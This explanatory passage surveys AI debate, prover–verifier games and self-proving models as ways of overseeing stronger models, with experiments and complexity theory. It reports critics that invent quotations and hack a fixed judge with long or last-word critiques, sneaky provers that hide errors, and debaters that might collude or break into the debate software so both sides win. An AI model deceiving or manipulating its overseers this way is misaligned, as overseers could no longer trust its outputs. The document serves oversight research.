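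- **Unstable debates.** The question is whether the number of broken parts is odd, and the judge expects most parts to work. Each newly revealed broken part reverses a confident verdict, so the result depends on where the debate stops.
- **Distracting evidence.** A debater raises an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution, much like the passport and the expedited service. If time runs out before the opponent can explain the solution, the judge is left with a false impression. A debater can also stall with objections that each take several statements to answer.

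Honesty does better when each fact counts separately for or against an answer, as when a buyer weighs the pros and cons of a car. The judge's belief can then be written as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the answer is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each fact adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

final log-odds = starting log-odds + evidence for − evidence against

Both debaters do best by using their strongest evidence, and it no longer matters who speaks first. The only error comes from evidence that nobody had time to present. Suppose an undecided judge could hear facts that shift the log-odds by 2, 1 and 0.5 in favour and by 1.5 and 0.2 against, and each debater may reveal two. The final log-odds are 3 − 1.7 = 1.3, a probability of about 79%, compared with 86% if the judge heard all the evidence. Kovařík and Carey also show that debates can get close to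 the truth early if each further detail matters much less than the one before.

A developer can check for signs of error without an answer key by running the same debate in both speaking orders and comparing the judge's final beliefs. In their model, if reversing the order would change the judge's final belief from 30% to 70%, the debate can be wrong by 20 percentage points or more.

Feature debate leaves out general claims that debaters have to stand by, which help make the holiday debate short. Kovařík and Carey expect such claims to save time and favour debaters who describe the world accurately. In the machine example, the honest debater could claim that all ten parts work, and the opponent would then have to name a broken one.

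*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) gives a simple model in which the outcome of a two-player debate depends on the central claim, that the truth is easier to support. Both debaters know which of two answers is correct, and each mainly wants the human to choose the answer it gives. The human adds up the evidence without accounting for how the debaters selected it. If the debate is long enough, both debaters give whichever answer is slightly easier to support, true or false, even if they would slightly prefer the human to choose the other. With three debaters, there is no tie for the evidence to break, and the result depends instead on whether the debaters slightly prefer the human to be right or wrong.

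### A human judge or a model

In the 2018 proposal, people judge some debates, and a model trained to predict their verdicts judges most of them. This model could be weaker than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Developers could test the model by comparing its verdicts with people's on the same debates.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained GPT-4-Turbo as a judge on human verdicts from earlier experiments. Before this training, the model agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. It was also overconfident, which made its stated probabilities a poor reward.

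Kenton and colleagues instead use an existing language model as the judge, without training it on human verdicts. They expect developers to use current models to judge the next generation, because a single attempt at a long task can be millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). People would design the debate's rules and audit the results.

This assumes that models respond to debates roughly as people do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for doubt. The researchers asked people and models about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the models, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3%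 to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The models had less room to improve, and the researchers had arranged for about half the people to start with a false belief about the topic. Even so, developers can't assume that a debate that helps people will also help a model.

### Why debate needs no answer key

Debate doesn't need the ground-truth labels that the language-model prover–verifier games depend on, because it rewards players according to the judge's verdict, which the judge reaches by reading the debate. Debate could therefore, in principle, be used for tasks that have no answer key. Without labels, it is harder for a developer to tell when to stop training, so a method that stays accurate without careful stopping is especially valuable for these tasks.

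Debate can also be used only during training, which saves the computation of running one for every question a user asks. Irving and colleagues note that a trained model only has to state its answer, because the prospect of a debate has already shaped how it answers. Kenton and colleagues keep only the first response of the model that solves the problem, and discard the critic and any later turns.

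Developers who keep only the first response may not need the other player to be honest. Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would be honest. Kenton and colleagues accept that their critic may lie, as long as the solver learns to give correct answers. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They also warn that models which are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. A developer worried about this could train the models for debate, then occasionally run full debates after deployment to look for bad behaviour.

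### Digits and short stories

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. They first trained a judge to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels, then kept it fixed. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. Two players then saw the whole image. One named the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones. The judge then decided which of the two digits better fitted the revealed pixels.

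The honest player won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. These rates aren't quite comparable to the judge's accuracy without debate, because the judge chose between two digits in the debate and among ten without it. But the liar also had an advantage, because the researchers tried all nine wrong digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded.

When the liar could change its claim during the game instead of committing to a digit in advance, the honest player's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The liar succeeded most often when it claimed that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. The players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest player couldn't show a blank space where an 8 would have a line.

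The experiment in "AI safety via debate" shows that honest players can beat liars when they choose the evidence well. It did not test whether debaters can learn to do this, because a search program chose every move by trying 10,000 continuations against the judge.

Arnesen and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to debate. They note that an earlier attempt to train debaters, by Radhakrishnan in 2023, had not made judges more accurate. The debaters argued over multiple-choice questions about short stories. The judge could read only the parts of a story that the debaters quoted, and the system checked that the quotations were accurate. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Each gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech in reply.

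At each turn, the researchers sampled two speeches for the same side, played out the rest of the debate from each, and used the judge's confidence in that side as that speech's reward. They then trained the model to prefer the speech with the higher reward. The reward did not use the correct answers.

After training, the debaters beat their earlier selves 82.5% of the time. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when judging debates between the trained debaters than between copies of the initial model. Consultants trained to persuade the same judge without an opponent also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate. The debaters almost doubled the number of words they quoted from the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters' success also carried over to an untrained GPT-4o judge much better than the consultants' did. This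 suggests that the debaters learned generally useful ways of arguing, while the consultants learned to exploit one judge.

But the results offer little support for the central claim, because refutation seemed to contribute almost nothing. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when it read two consultants' speeches side by side, though neither consultant had seen the other's speech. The judge was just as accurate in debates with only one speech per side, which left no room for refutation. It seems to have benefited mainly from seeing evidence for both answers. Because the researchers assigned the answers, the experiment also couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to choose better ones.

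### Reinforcement learning in 2026

The experiment by Kenton and colleagues tests this directly, because one debater has to solve a mathematics problem and accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct. The solver, Alice, and the critic, Bob, are the same model with different prompts, and both may reason privately before writing. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. The judge can solve about 67% of the test problems itself, and the solver soon exceeds that accuracy.

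Kenton and colleagues compared the debate with training against the judge without a critic, and with training on the correct answers:

| Training method | Highest accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. This gain is modest, and the researchers acknowledge that they overstate its certainty by treating repeated attempts at one problem as independent. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling, as it did without a critic. The judge's verdicts also tracked correctness for much longer.

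The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. With this weaker judge, a third turn, in which Alice replied to Bob, improved both the judge's reliability and the solver's accuracy. Accuracy then nearly matched that of the normal judge with two turns. The third turn made no difference with the normal judge.

In two-turn debates with the weakened judge, Bob, the critic, mostly bluffed by inventing quotations or falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem. Even with the normal judge, Bob rarely conceded by the end of training, because the reward overrode the usual prompt's instruction to confirm correct solutions. The reward also overrode the researchers' instruction to Alice to give wrong answers. Alice learned to ignore it and reached about the usual accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because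 misbehaviour that a model has learned may be harder to remove than misbehaviour it was told to show.

The method also needed a limit of between 50 and 150 words on Bob's critiques. In preliminary experiments without one, Bob wrote at length, won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably leads players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. But a short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

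Another test kept Alice's solutions fixed and used labels to reward Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict. Bob improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The central claim requires a debater who can both spot a lie and convince the judge, and convincing this judge was difficult.

### Why a similar study found more judge hacking

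Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics. The solver became more accurate, but the judge became less reliable as training went on. The main differences in design are these:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
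| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model |
| Problems | Hard, with room for improvement | Easier, and largely solved at the start |
| Length limits | Up to 150 words for critiques | 768 tokens for each turn and for private reasoning |

With the Llama judge, debate's accuracy fell between that of a solver trained without a critic and that of one trained on correct answers. With the stronger Qwen judge, the methods were hard to tell apart. These comparisons come from a single set of runs, so they are weak evidence about which method is better.

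The critic in this study learned to condemn almost every solution harshly and emphatically. In the four-turn version, it sometimes began by agreeing with the solver, then declared the solution wrong in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. As a result, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. This happened quickly with the Llama judge and more slowly with the Qwen judge.

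Accuracy could still rise because these mistakes were mostly false rejections. Even if correct solutions usually lose, the solver has a reason to improve as long as they lose less often than incorrect ones. In the baseline of Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, the solver made the judge accept wrong answers and was rewarded for them. False rejections can still do harm, because if the critic won every debate, all solutions would receive the same reward and the solver would have nothing to learn from.

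Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of them, so Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues think this restriction weakened the model artificially. Kenton and colleagues also used more capable models and updated all of the model's parameters. The limit on critiques probably matters at least as much, since their critic dominated the game without it. Speaking last can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in their two-turn debates. Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

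Mathematics may also be an awkward test for debate. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning. A critic who finds a faulty step hasn't shown that the answer is wrong, so the judge may have to solve the problem anyway. But a mathematical mistake is easier to demonstrate than one in a summary or a research plan, where a persuasive but wrong argument may be harder to tell from a sound one.

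## Who is trained, who is held fixed, and where does the adversarial pressure fall?

Prover–verifier games and debate train different players. This affects whether a developer needs ground-truth labels, and it makes some failures more likely than others.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) use a third design in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. They train a prover against a fixed, hand-written verifier and call the result a self-proving model.

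### The designs side by side

Each design has variants, so the table describes one experiment of each kind. It includes the decoupled game, in which a separate translator rewrites the solver's work.

| | Prover–verifier game | Decoupled game | Debate | Self-proving model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Kirchner and colleagues | Kim and Lee | Kenton and colleagues | Amit and colleagues |
| Who learns during the game | Prover and verifier, in turn | Translator and verifier, in turn | One model, as both solver and critic | Prover |
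| Who stays fixed | Nobody | Solver | Judge | Verifier |
| What the stronger model learns from | Verifier's score, adjusted by the label | Verifier's score, adjusted by the label and the solver's answer | Judge's votes | Accepted proofs, or the verifier's decisions |
| Labels | Needed for both players | Needed for both players | Not needed | Not needed once the verifier exists, except to prepare worked proofs |
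| What the adversary attacks | Verifier | Verifier | Solver's claim | No separate adversary |
| What the checker sees | Problem and one solution | Problem and one translation | Problem, solution and critique | Problem, answer and proof |
| What the developer keeps | Helpful prover, and the verifier and sneaky prover for other uses | Solver and faithful translator | Solver | Prover, with the verifier checking each answer |

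A prover–verifier game gives the developer a better verifier as well as a better prover. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by giving each round's verifier equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from that round's helpful prover. The solution the verifier scored highest was correct more often in later rounds. Debate leaves the judge unchanged, although the developer can keep the critic to assist the judge.

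### What a wrong solution earns

In the problem about Shawna's father, the correct answer is 45, and one wrong solution reaches 75 by multiplying Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3. Suppose the verifier's convincingness score for this solution is 0.6 above the batch average. Under the signed reward, the prover receives +0.6 if it wrote the solution in the sneaky role and −0.6 if in the helpful role. The sign depends on the correctness label, which a program sets by comparing 75 with the answer key.

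In a debate, a solver might present the same solution, and a critic might object that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, not five times. If the judge is not persuaded by the objection and gives the solver 0.7, the solver's reward is 0.7 and the critic's is 0.3. Nobody consults the answer key, so the same verdict would produce the same rewards if 75 were correct.

| Player | Reward if the solution is wrong | Reward if the solution is right |
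|---|---|---|
| Sneaky prover | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Helpful prover | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Debater defending the solution | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Debater attacking the solution | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In a debate, the truth can affect the rewards only through the judge. A critic should usually do better when it has a real mistake to point out. If so, correct solutions earn more on average and training favours them. In this example, however, the critic told the truth and lost. If an invented objection would have earned 0.5, training would favour inventing one.

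In some prover–verifier games, the correct label affects the prover only through the verifier. In the original game by Anil and colleagues, the prover's loss depends only on the verifier's verdict, just as a debater's reward depends only on the judge's. The label appears only in the verifier's loss, so it affects the prover after the verifier has learned to distrust the arguments that misled it.

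In the decoupled game, the faithful translator must repeat the solver's answer even when it is wrong. In that case, Kim and Lee reverse the sign of the reward for a convincing translation, so a score of +0.6 earns −0.6. But a translation that scores below average earns a fixed −2 whether the answer is right or wrong, so the translator has little reason to make a wrong answer look doubtful.

### Whom the adversary attacks

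The sneaky prover attacks the verifier, and its solutions become labelled examples in the next round. If the verifier has overlooked confusions between "three times" and "five times", solutions that exploit this mistake expose it, and training on their labels teaches the verifier to look for such confusions.

In a debate, the critic attacks the solver's claim that the father is 75. A good objection can lead the judge to the right verdict on this problem, but the judge learns nothing from it. If the judge is too easily persuaded by long critiques, it will still be so in the next debate, and either side can try to exploit that.

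Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques for this reason. Their judge was fixed, so they had to change the rules instead. Other rule changes include checking that quotations are accurate and making debaters commit to an answer in advance. Each one prevents a particular kind of manipulation, but the developer has to notice it first.

A judge's bias may cancel out if both debaters can exploit it. If a judge is impressed by technical vocabulary and both debaters use plenty of it, the verdict may be much the same as if neither had. The bias doesn't cancel out when it favours particular answers or when one role has more opportunity to exploit it, as when the critic speaks last.

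In the handwritten-digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge's mistakes on random pixels were spread fairly widely across the digits, but successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. The liar had found the judge's weak points, and the honest player couldn't exploit them in the same way because it had to defend the true digit.

In a prover–verifier game, the developer would retrain the judge on the liar's pixels, labelled with the correct digits. Irving and colleagues deliberately avoided this. They argue that training the judge together with the debaters would be a particularly bad test of debate, because it assumes access to the truth, which debate is supposed to do without.

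Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely to keep working as models improve than repeated updates to the checker are, because debate uses the model's own abilities to help the judge, so a better solver comes with a better critic. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the critic's ability to expose errors growing at least as fast as the solver's ability to hide them. Their experiment also compared debate only with an unassisted fixed judge and with an answer key, and did not include a judge that learned during training.

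### One model in two roles

The phrase "single prover" can be misleading. The helpful and sneaky provers share one set of weights, but so do the solver and the critic in the debate by Kenton and colleagues.

Unlike the provers, opponents in a debate can respond to each other. Kirchner and colleagues describe their game as similar to a debate in which both sides speak once, at the same time, for different answers. But they consider it closer to consultancy, because the verifier never sees both sides together. The helpful prover cannot point out, for example, that the sneaky prover used the wrong multiplier.

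Calling the debate judge "fixed" also needs qualification. The judge model that Irving and colleagues proposed and the one that Arnesen and colleagues trained both learn from human verdicts, which may be wrong. Hammond and Adam-Day instead train the judge on ground-truth labels. In their experiment on checking programs, the debaters and the judge learn together over eight rounds. Like a prover–verifier game, this version of debate can correct the judge's mistakes, but it needs ground-truth labels to do so.

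A developer must therefore decide separately whether the checker should receive input from an opponent and whether it should learn from labels. The checker does both in Hammond and Adam-Day's version and neither in a self-proving model.

### A verifier that never learns

The verifier for a self-proving model is an ordinary program, and a person proves in advance that it is sound. For every problem and every wrong answer, it accepts with probability at most a small number s, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and has read the program.

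Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6, the largest number that divides both. The model gives this answer with two more integers as its proof, here −1 and 1. The verifier checks that 6 divides 12 and 18, and that

(−1 × 12) + (1 × 18) = 6.

Any number that divides both 12 and 18 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A prover that answers 3 cannot complete the proof, because adding multiples of 12 and 18 always gives a multiple of 6. A prover that answers 12 fails the first check, because 12 does not divide 18. The value of s is therefore zero for this task.

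The researchers propose two ways to train the prover. In the first, the prover imitates recorded exchanges that ended in the verifier's acceptance. In the second, it writes its own proofs and learns from those the verifier accepts. The second method needs no worked proofs, but the prover must already succeed some of the time, so training can begin with imitation.

They trained a small model on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

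| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Imitating proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Imitation, then learning from the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning from the verifier took four million training steps, compared with 100,000 for imitation. Showing the model some of the intermediate steps of the calculation worked much better, and also let it prove answers that needed more steps than it had been shown.

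The gap between the two columns is the share of answers that are correct but lack a valid proof. After imitation alone, the verifier rejected almost 40% of the answers, and nearly all of these were right. Rejecting correct answers is a failure of completeness and leaves soundness intact. If the verifier accepts a share β of a model's answers, then at least a share β − s of all the model's answers is correct. A learned verifier or a debate judge provides no such guarantee.

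Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a widely used way to train language models, as an implementation of their second method. Kenton and colleagues used this kind of training as the upper benchmark for debate. Their checker compared each final answer with an answer key, so unlike the divisor verifier, it could only check problems whose answers were already known.

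The drawback is that someone has to write a sound verifier for the task. This is possible for greatest common divisors and formal mathematics, but nobody knows how to do it for a research plan. The methods tested so far also require a separate model for each task. Worked proofs can be hard to obtain. A developer can sometimes choose a solution first and construct a problem to fit it, but Amit and colleagues warn that the model may then learn the pattern of construction instead of a general skill.

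The guarantee also assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person reviewing a model's answer may make mistakes. If they do, the guarantee no longer applies, even if the procedure they are following is sound.

### Failures when the verifier learns

A verifier can fail on attacks that were absent from its training. Hammond and Adam-Day explain that labelled examples may not prevent this, because training usually reduces a verifier's average error, while soundness concerns its worst error. They prove that a low average is enough under certain conditions, which do not always hold. One condition is that the worst error on the training examples is close to the worst error anywhere.

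As a remedy, they suggest adding another player that searches for the problems on which the verifier does worst. This player must be able to produce any problem, and the developer must know the correct answer to each one it produces.

Experience with image classifiers also gives reason for caution. Kirchner and colleagues describe their method as adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs designed to fool it, and they note that a decade of work on defending image classifiers against such inputs had only limited success. Their verifiers became harder to fool with some new attacks, but the tests were limited.

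Improvements in the verifier may also not help the people it stands in for. The verifier is trained on thousands of labelled deceptions, but a person who later reads the solutions has seen none, so that person benefits only if what makes a solution clear to the verifier also makes it clear to people. This seems to have happened with the helpful prover's solutions, but not measurably when the verifier's score was the only reward.

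Kirchner and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the validity of small portions of each of the sneaky prover's solutions. Over the rounds, the average rating rose, while the rating of the worst portion stayed very low. The mistakes were concentrated in fewer places. GPT-4 could still find them, but a hurried human reader could easily skip the line with the mistake.

The method also depends on the model being able to explain its solutions in words. People easily recognise a face, for example, but find it hard to explain in writing how they know whose it is. On a task like this, a verifier that reads explanations would have little to check.

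### Failures when only the debaters learn

If the judge never learns, its biases persist throughout training. As Liu and colleagues put it, exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. Irving and colleagues worry about a debater who opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. The debate follows a single line of argument, which may rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. The honest debater may then have no chance to defend those premises.

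Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to better ones, or teaching people to judge. A majority vote removes mistakes that differ from one judge to the next, but not mistakes that most of them share. Carro and colleagues cite work by Voudouris and colleagues suggesting that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce this risk. Several copies of one model would probably make a poor jury, since they are likely to share blind spots.

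Debate can also fail because one side is stronger. Using the same weights for both sides gives them the same knowledge, but the roles may still be unequal. For an advantage from speaking first or second, Irving and colleagues suggest three remedies:

- Both debaters speak at the same time.
- They debate the question twice with the order reversed, and the judge compares their overall performance.
- The judge gives the disadvantaged side a head start, as Go does by awarding extra points to the second player.

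These remedies suit debates in which both sides have the same task, but a solver and a critic have different tasks, and one may be easier to learn. Kenton and colleagues needed their word limit even though the solver and the critic shared all their weights. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter of the usual rate to keep training stable, and used only about half of each batch to train the solver. As a result, debate took longer to reach its best accuracy.

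Equally matched debaters can still be too strong for the judge. Elasky and colleagues summarise an earlier comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but all four games became less reliable as the overseen model grew stronger.

A debater who expects to lose may also gamble. If only winning counts, a misleading argument with a small chance of success is better than an honest one with none. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge award a graded score, so that a risky argument that is worse on average also scores lower on average. The shares in the 0.7 and 0.3 example are graded scores of this kind.

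Collusion is a different kind of failure, in which the debaters stop opposing each other. The zero-sum reward is meant to prevent this, since one side can gain only if the other loses. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected this because two models could then agree on a consistent lie. They also describe a capable model that breaks into the software running the debate and lets both sides win every time. The other debater could stop this by reporting the attempt, but once the attack succeeds, that debater has nothing to gain from reporting it.

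Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it works. They expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. The opponent could tell that the solver's answer of 75 was a deliberate lie, but it would still have to convince the judge.

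## How much can a weak checker verify with one prover, and how much with two?

Even if the players were perfectly trained, a weak checker could not verify the answers to some questions. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, offers a way to find that limit.

### P, NP and PSPACE

For this purpose, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast program and gave the models unlimited computing power. "Fast" here means polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Three classes of problem matter:

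- **P** contains the problems that the fast program can solve alone, such as finding a number in a sorted list.
- **NP** contains the problems where the program can check a "yes" answer if someone supplies the right evidence. Finding the factors of a large number may take extremely long, but checking them takes one multiplication.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. A program can work through the possible games one at a time and reuse the same memory for each.

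Each class contains the one before it, and researchers believe that each is strictly larger.

A single message from one prover gives NP, because the checker has only the question and the message to work with. Write H(q, x) = 1 if the checker accepts message x as an answer to question q. The prover can succeed if

∃x: H(q, x) = 1,

which means that at least one convincing message exists. The language-model prover–verifier games have this form.

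If an opponent may reply with y, the condition becomes

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1.

Alice now needs a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another layer, and if the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debates can settle any problem in PSPACE. They can't settle problems outside PSPACE, because a program with enough memory for one debate can work through all possible debates one at a time.

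### Counting primes by debate

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting the primes that have at most n binary digits. The judge can quickly test whether one number is prime, but there are 2ⁿ numbers to test, and the best algorithm known in 2018 still took about 2^(n/2) steps. A prover can show that a large prime exists by naming it, but nobody knows a short message that proves the exact count.

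In a debate, Alice states the total and then splits it into a count for the lower half of the range and a count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob picks a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and so on. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13):

| Range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Bob's choice |
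|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 + 3 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 15 |

Alice ended up claiming that 15 is prime, so she loses. The judge only had to add small numbers and check whether one number was prime. For numbers of up to a thousand binary digits, the debate would take a thousand rounds, although the range contains far more numbers than any computer could test. If Alice gives the true total, Bob can't pick a half with a false count.

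Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only". They don't expect practical training to produce models that can solve everything in PSPACE.

### One prover can reach PSPACE too

The debate that takes the checker from NP to PSPACE adds many more turns as well as a second prover, so the gain can't be attributed to the second prover alone. In 1992, Adi Shamir published a proof that a checker who questions a single prover over many rounds, choosing the questions at random, can also verify everything in PSPACE. The theorem is usually written IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs.

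Without Bob, the checker doesn't know which half of Alice's count is false. If it chose a half at random, it would pick the false one only half the time in each round, and over many rounds it would almost certainly lose track of the lie. Interactive proofs solve this with algebra, by treating the two halves as points on a curve and having the checker ask about a random third point.

In the prime example, Alice claims 4 for the lower half and 3 for the upper half, which are the values of the line 4 − X at X = 0 and X = 1. The true counts are 4 and 2, which lie on the line 4 − 2X. The two lines meet only at X = 0, so almost any X the checker picks leaves Alice defending a false value. If the checker picks X = 5, for example, she has to defend −1 when the true value is −6. Practical protocols use modular arithmetic and often use curves instead of lines, but two different curves of low degree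 still meet at only a few points. At the end, the checker evaluates the formula behind the curve at a single point and finds that Alice's claim is false.

For problems with an exact mathematical definition, a weak checker can verify all of PSPACE, rather than only NP, by asking one prover many rounds of random questions. The number of provers therefore does not explain the gap between the two classes.

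### What the second prover adds

Tasks that need oversight often include steps that can't be reduced to a formula, such as deciding whether a contract clause is acceptable. Computer scientists model such a step as an oracle, a source of answers that a program can query but not inspect. An oracle can represent human judgement, a search engine or a database.

Shamir's method depends on the checker being able to insert any value of X into a formula, including values that correspond to no real range of numbers. The checker can't question a lawyer this way, because a lawyer can give an opinion on clause 5 but not on clause 5.7. No cleverer method could fill this gap in every case. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE is false once the computations may consult a black box.

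Debate's result still holds with an oracle, because Bob always points to a real step that the judge can check by asking the oracle. A proof system that still works with any oracle is said to relativise.

| Arrangement | Problems the checker can settle | Does the result survive an oracle? |
|---|---|---|
| No prover | P | Yes |
| One prover, one message | NP | Yes |
| One prover, many rounds of random questions | PSPACE | No |
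| Two opposing provers, many rounds | PSPACE | Yes |

Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall argued in 2025 that an interactive proof result "must relativize", meaning that it must hold for every oracle, to be relevant to AI safety. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* gives one reason, which is that nobody knows what abilities future models will have. A result that relativizes will hold whatever those abilities turn out to be.

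### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, so the honest debater might need an infeasible amount of computation to win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed doubly-efficient debates, in which the honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself and the judge needs far less. The honest debater must win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

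For a task with T steps, the simplest protocol works like this:

1. Alice writes out every step, including her prediction of each answer a human would give.
2. Bob names one step that he believes is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it uses, and asks a human at most one question. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, because correct steps lead to the correct answer. Bob can find such a step by doing the task himself. If every step is right, any step Bob names will pass the check. For a task with T steps, each honest debater does work proportional to T log T, while the number of questions for the human stays the same regardless of T.

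Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses and is acceptable only if every clause is. Alice reports that every clause is acceptable. If clause 7,214 lets one party cancel without notice, Bob points it out, and a lawyer reads only that clause.

This protocol uses cross-examination, which lets the judge read selected parts of the debate and question separate copies of each debater. Without it, the judge can still use the halving procedure from the prime example, but must read a snapshot of the computation's whole memory at each stage. Cross-examination also lets debate solve problems beyond PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

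### When people disagree

Human answers vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version for an oracle that gives each answer with some probability. In their example, a researcher asks whether caffeine improves students' learning and tells the model to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. One debater, Alice, predicts that 75% of raters would call a study flawed. She and the other debater, Bob, then generate a random number together, so that neither can control it, and use it to treat the study as flawed with 75% probability. If Bob thinks the prediction is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge polls raters. Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 75%.

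The honest side is guaranteed to win at least 60% of such debates, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can raise this figure. The number of human judgements needed grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the task is to small changes in human opinion. If the probabilities of the human answers change by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result changes by at most K points. The method therefore saves effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T.

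The contract fails this condition. If people wrongly objected to 1% of good clauses, almost no contract of 10,000 clauses would pass, so K is close to the number of clauses and the theorem does not guarantee any saving. A developer could make the task less sensitive by asking several people about each clause and taking the majority view, as long as most people agree.

Even for an insensitive task, the "constant number of judgements" can be very large. With K = 1, the constants in the written proof require about 20 million samples of human judgement at the disputed step. The researchers presumably chose these constants to simplify the proof, and a version they checked with the proof assistant Lean has different ones. But a developer would need much smaller constants to use this protocol with people.

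The theorems also require a version of the task that people could check step by step if they had enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the paper, explains why this version may be too long to write out. A model may have learned shortcuts from a huge amount of training data, and people might have to work through something comparable in size to reproduce its conclusion. Splitting the work recursively into smaller questions doesn't solve this when neither debater can tell which part is wrong.

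### How much the judge has to read

The judge's reading time matters, as does the number of questions put to people. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. The bits can come from the debate or the original input.

Their main technique treats the task as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he believes is wrong. In a circuit with s gates, Bob needs about log₂ s bits to name a gate. The judge reads those bits, then three more: the gate's output and its two inputs. The total is

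log₂ s + 3,

or about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates.

The researchers then apply the same technique to the judge's own checking procedure. Alice writes out the procedure, Bob names a faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. They prove that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by letting the program also use a fixed piece of advice for each input length.

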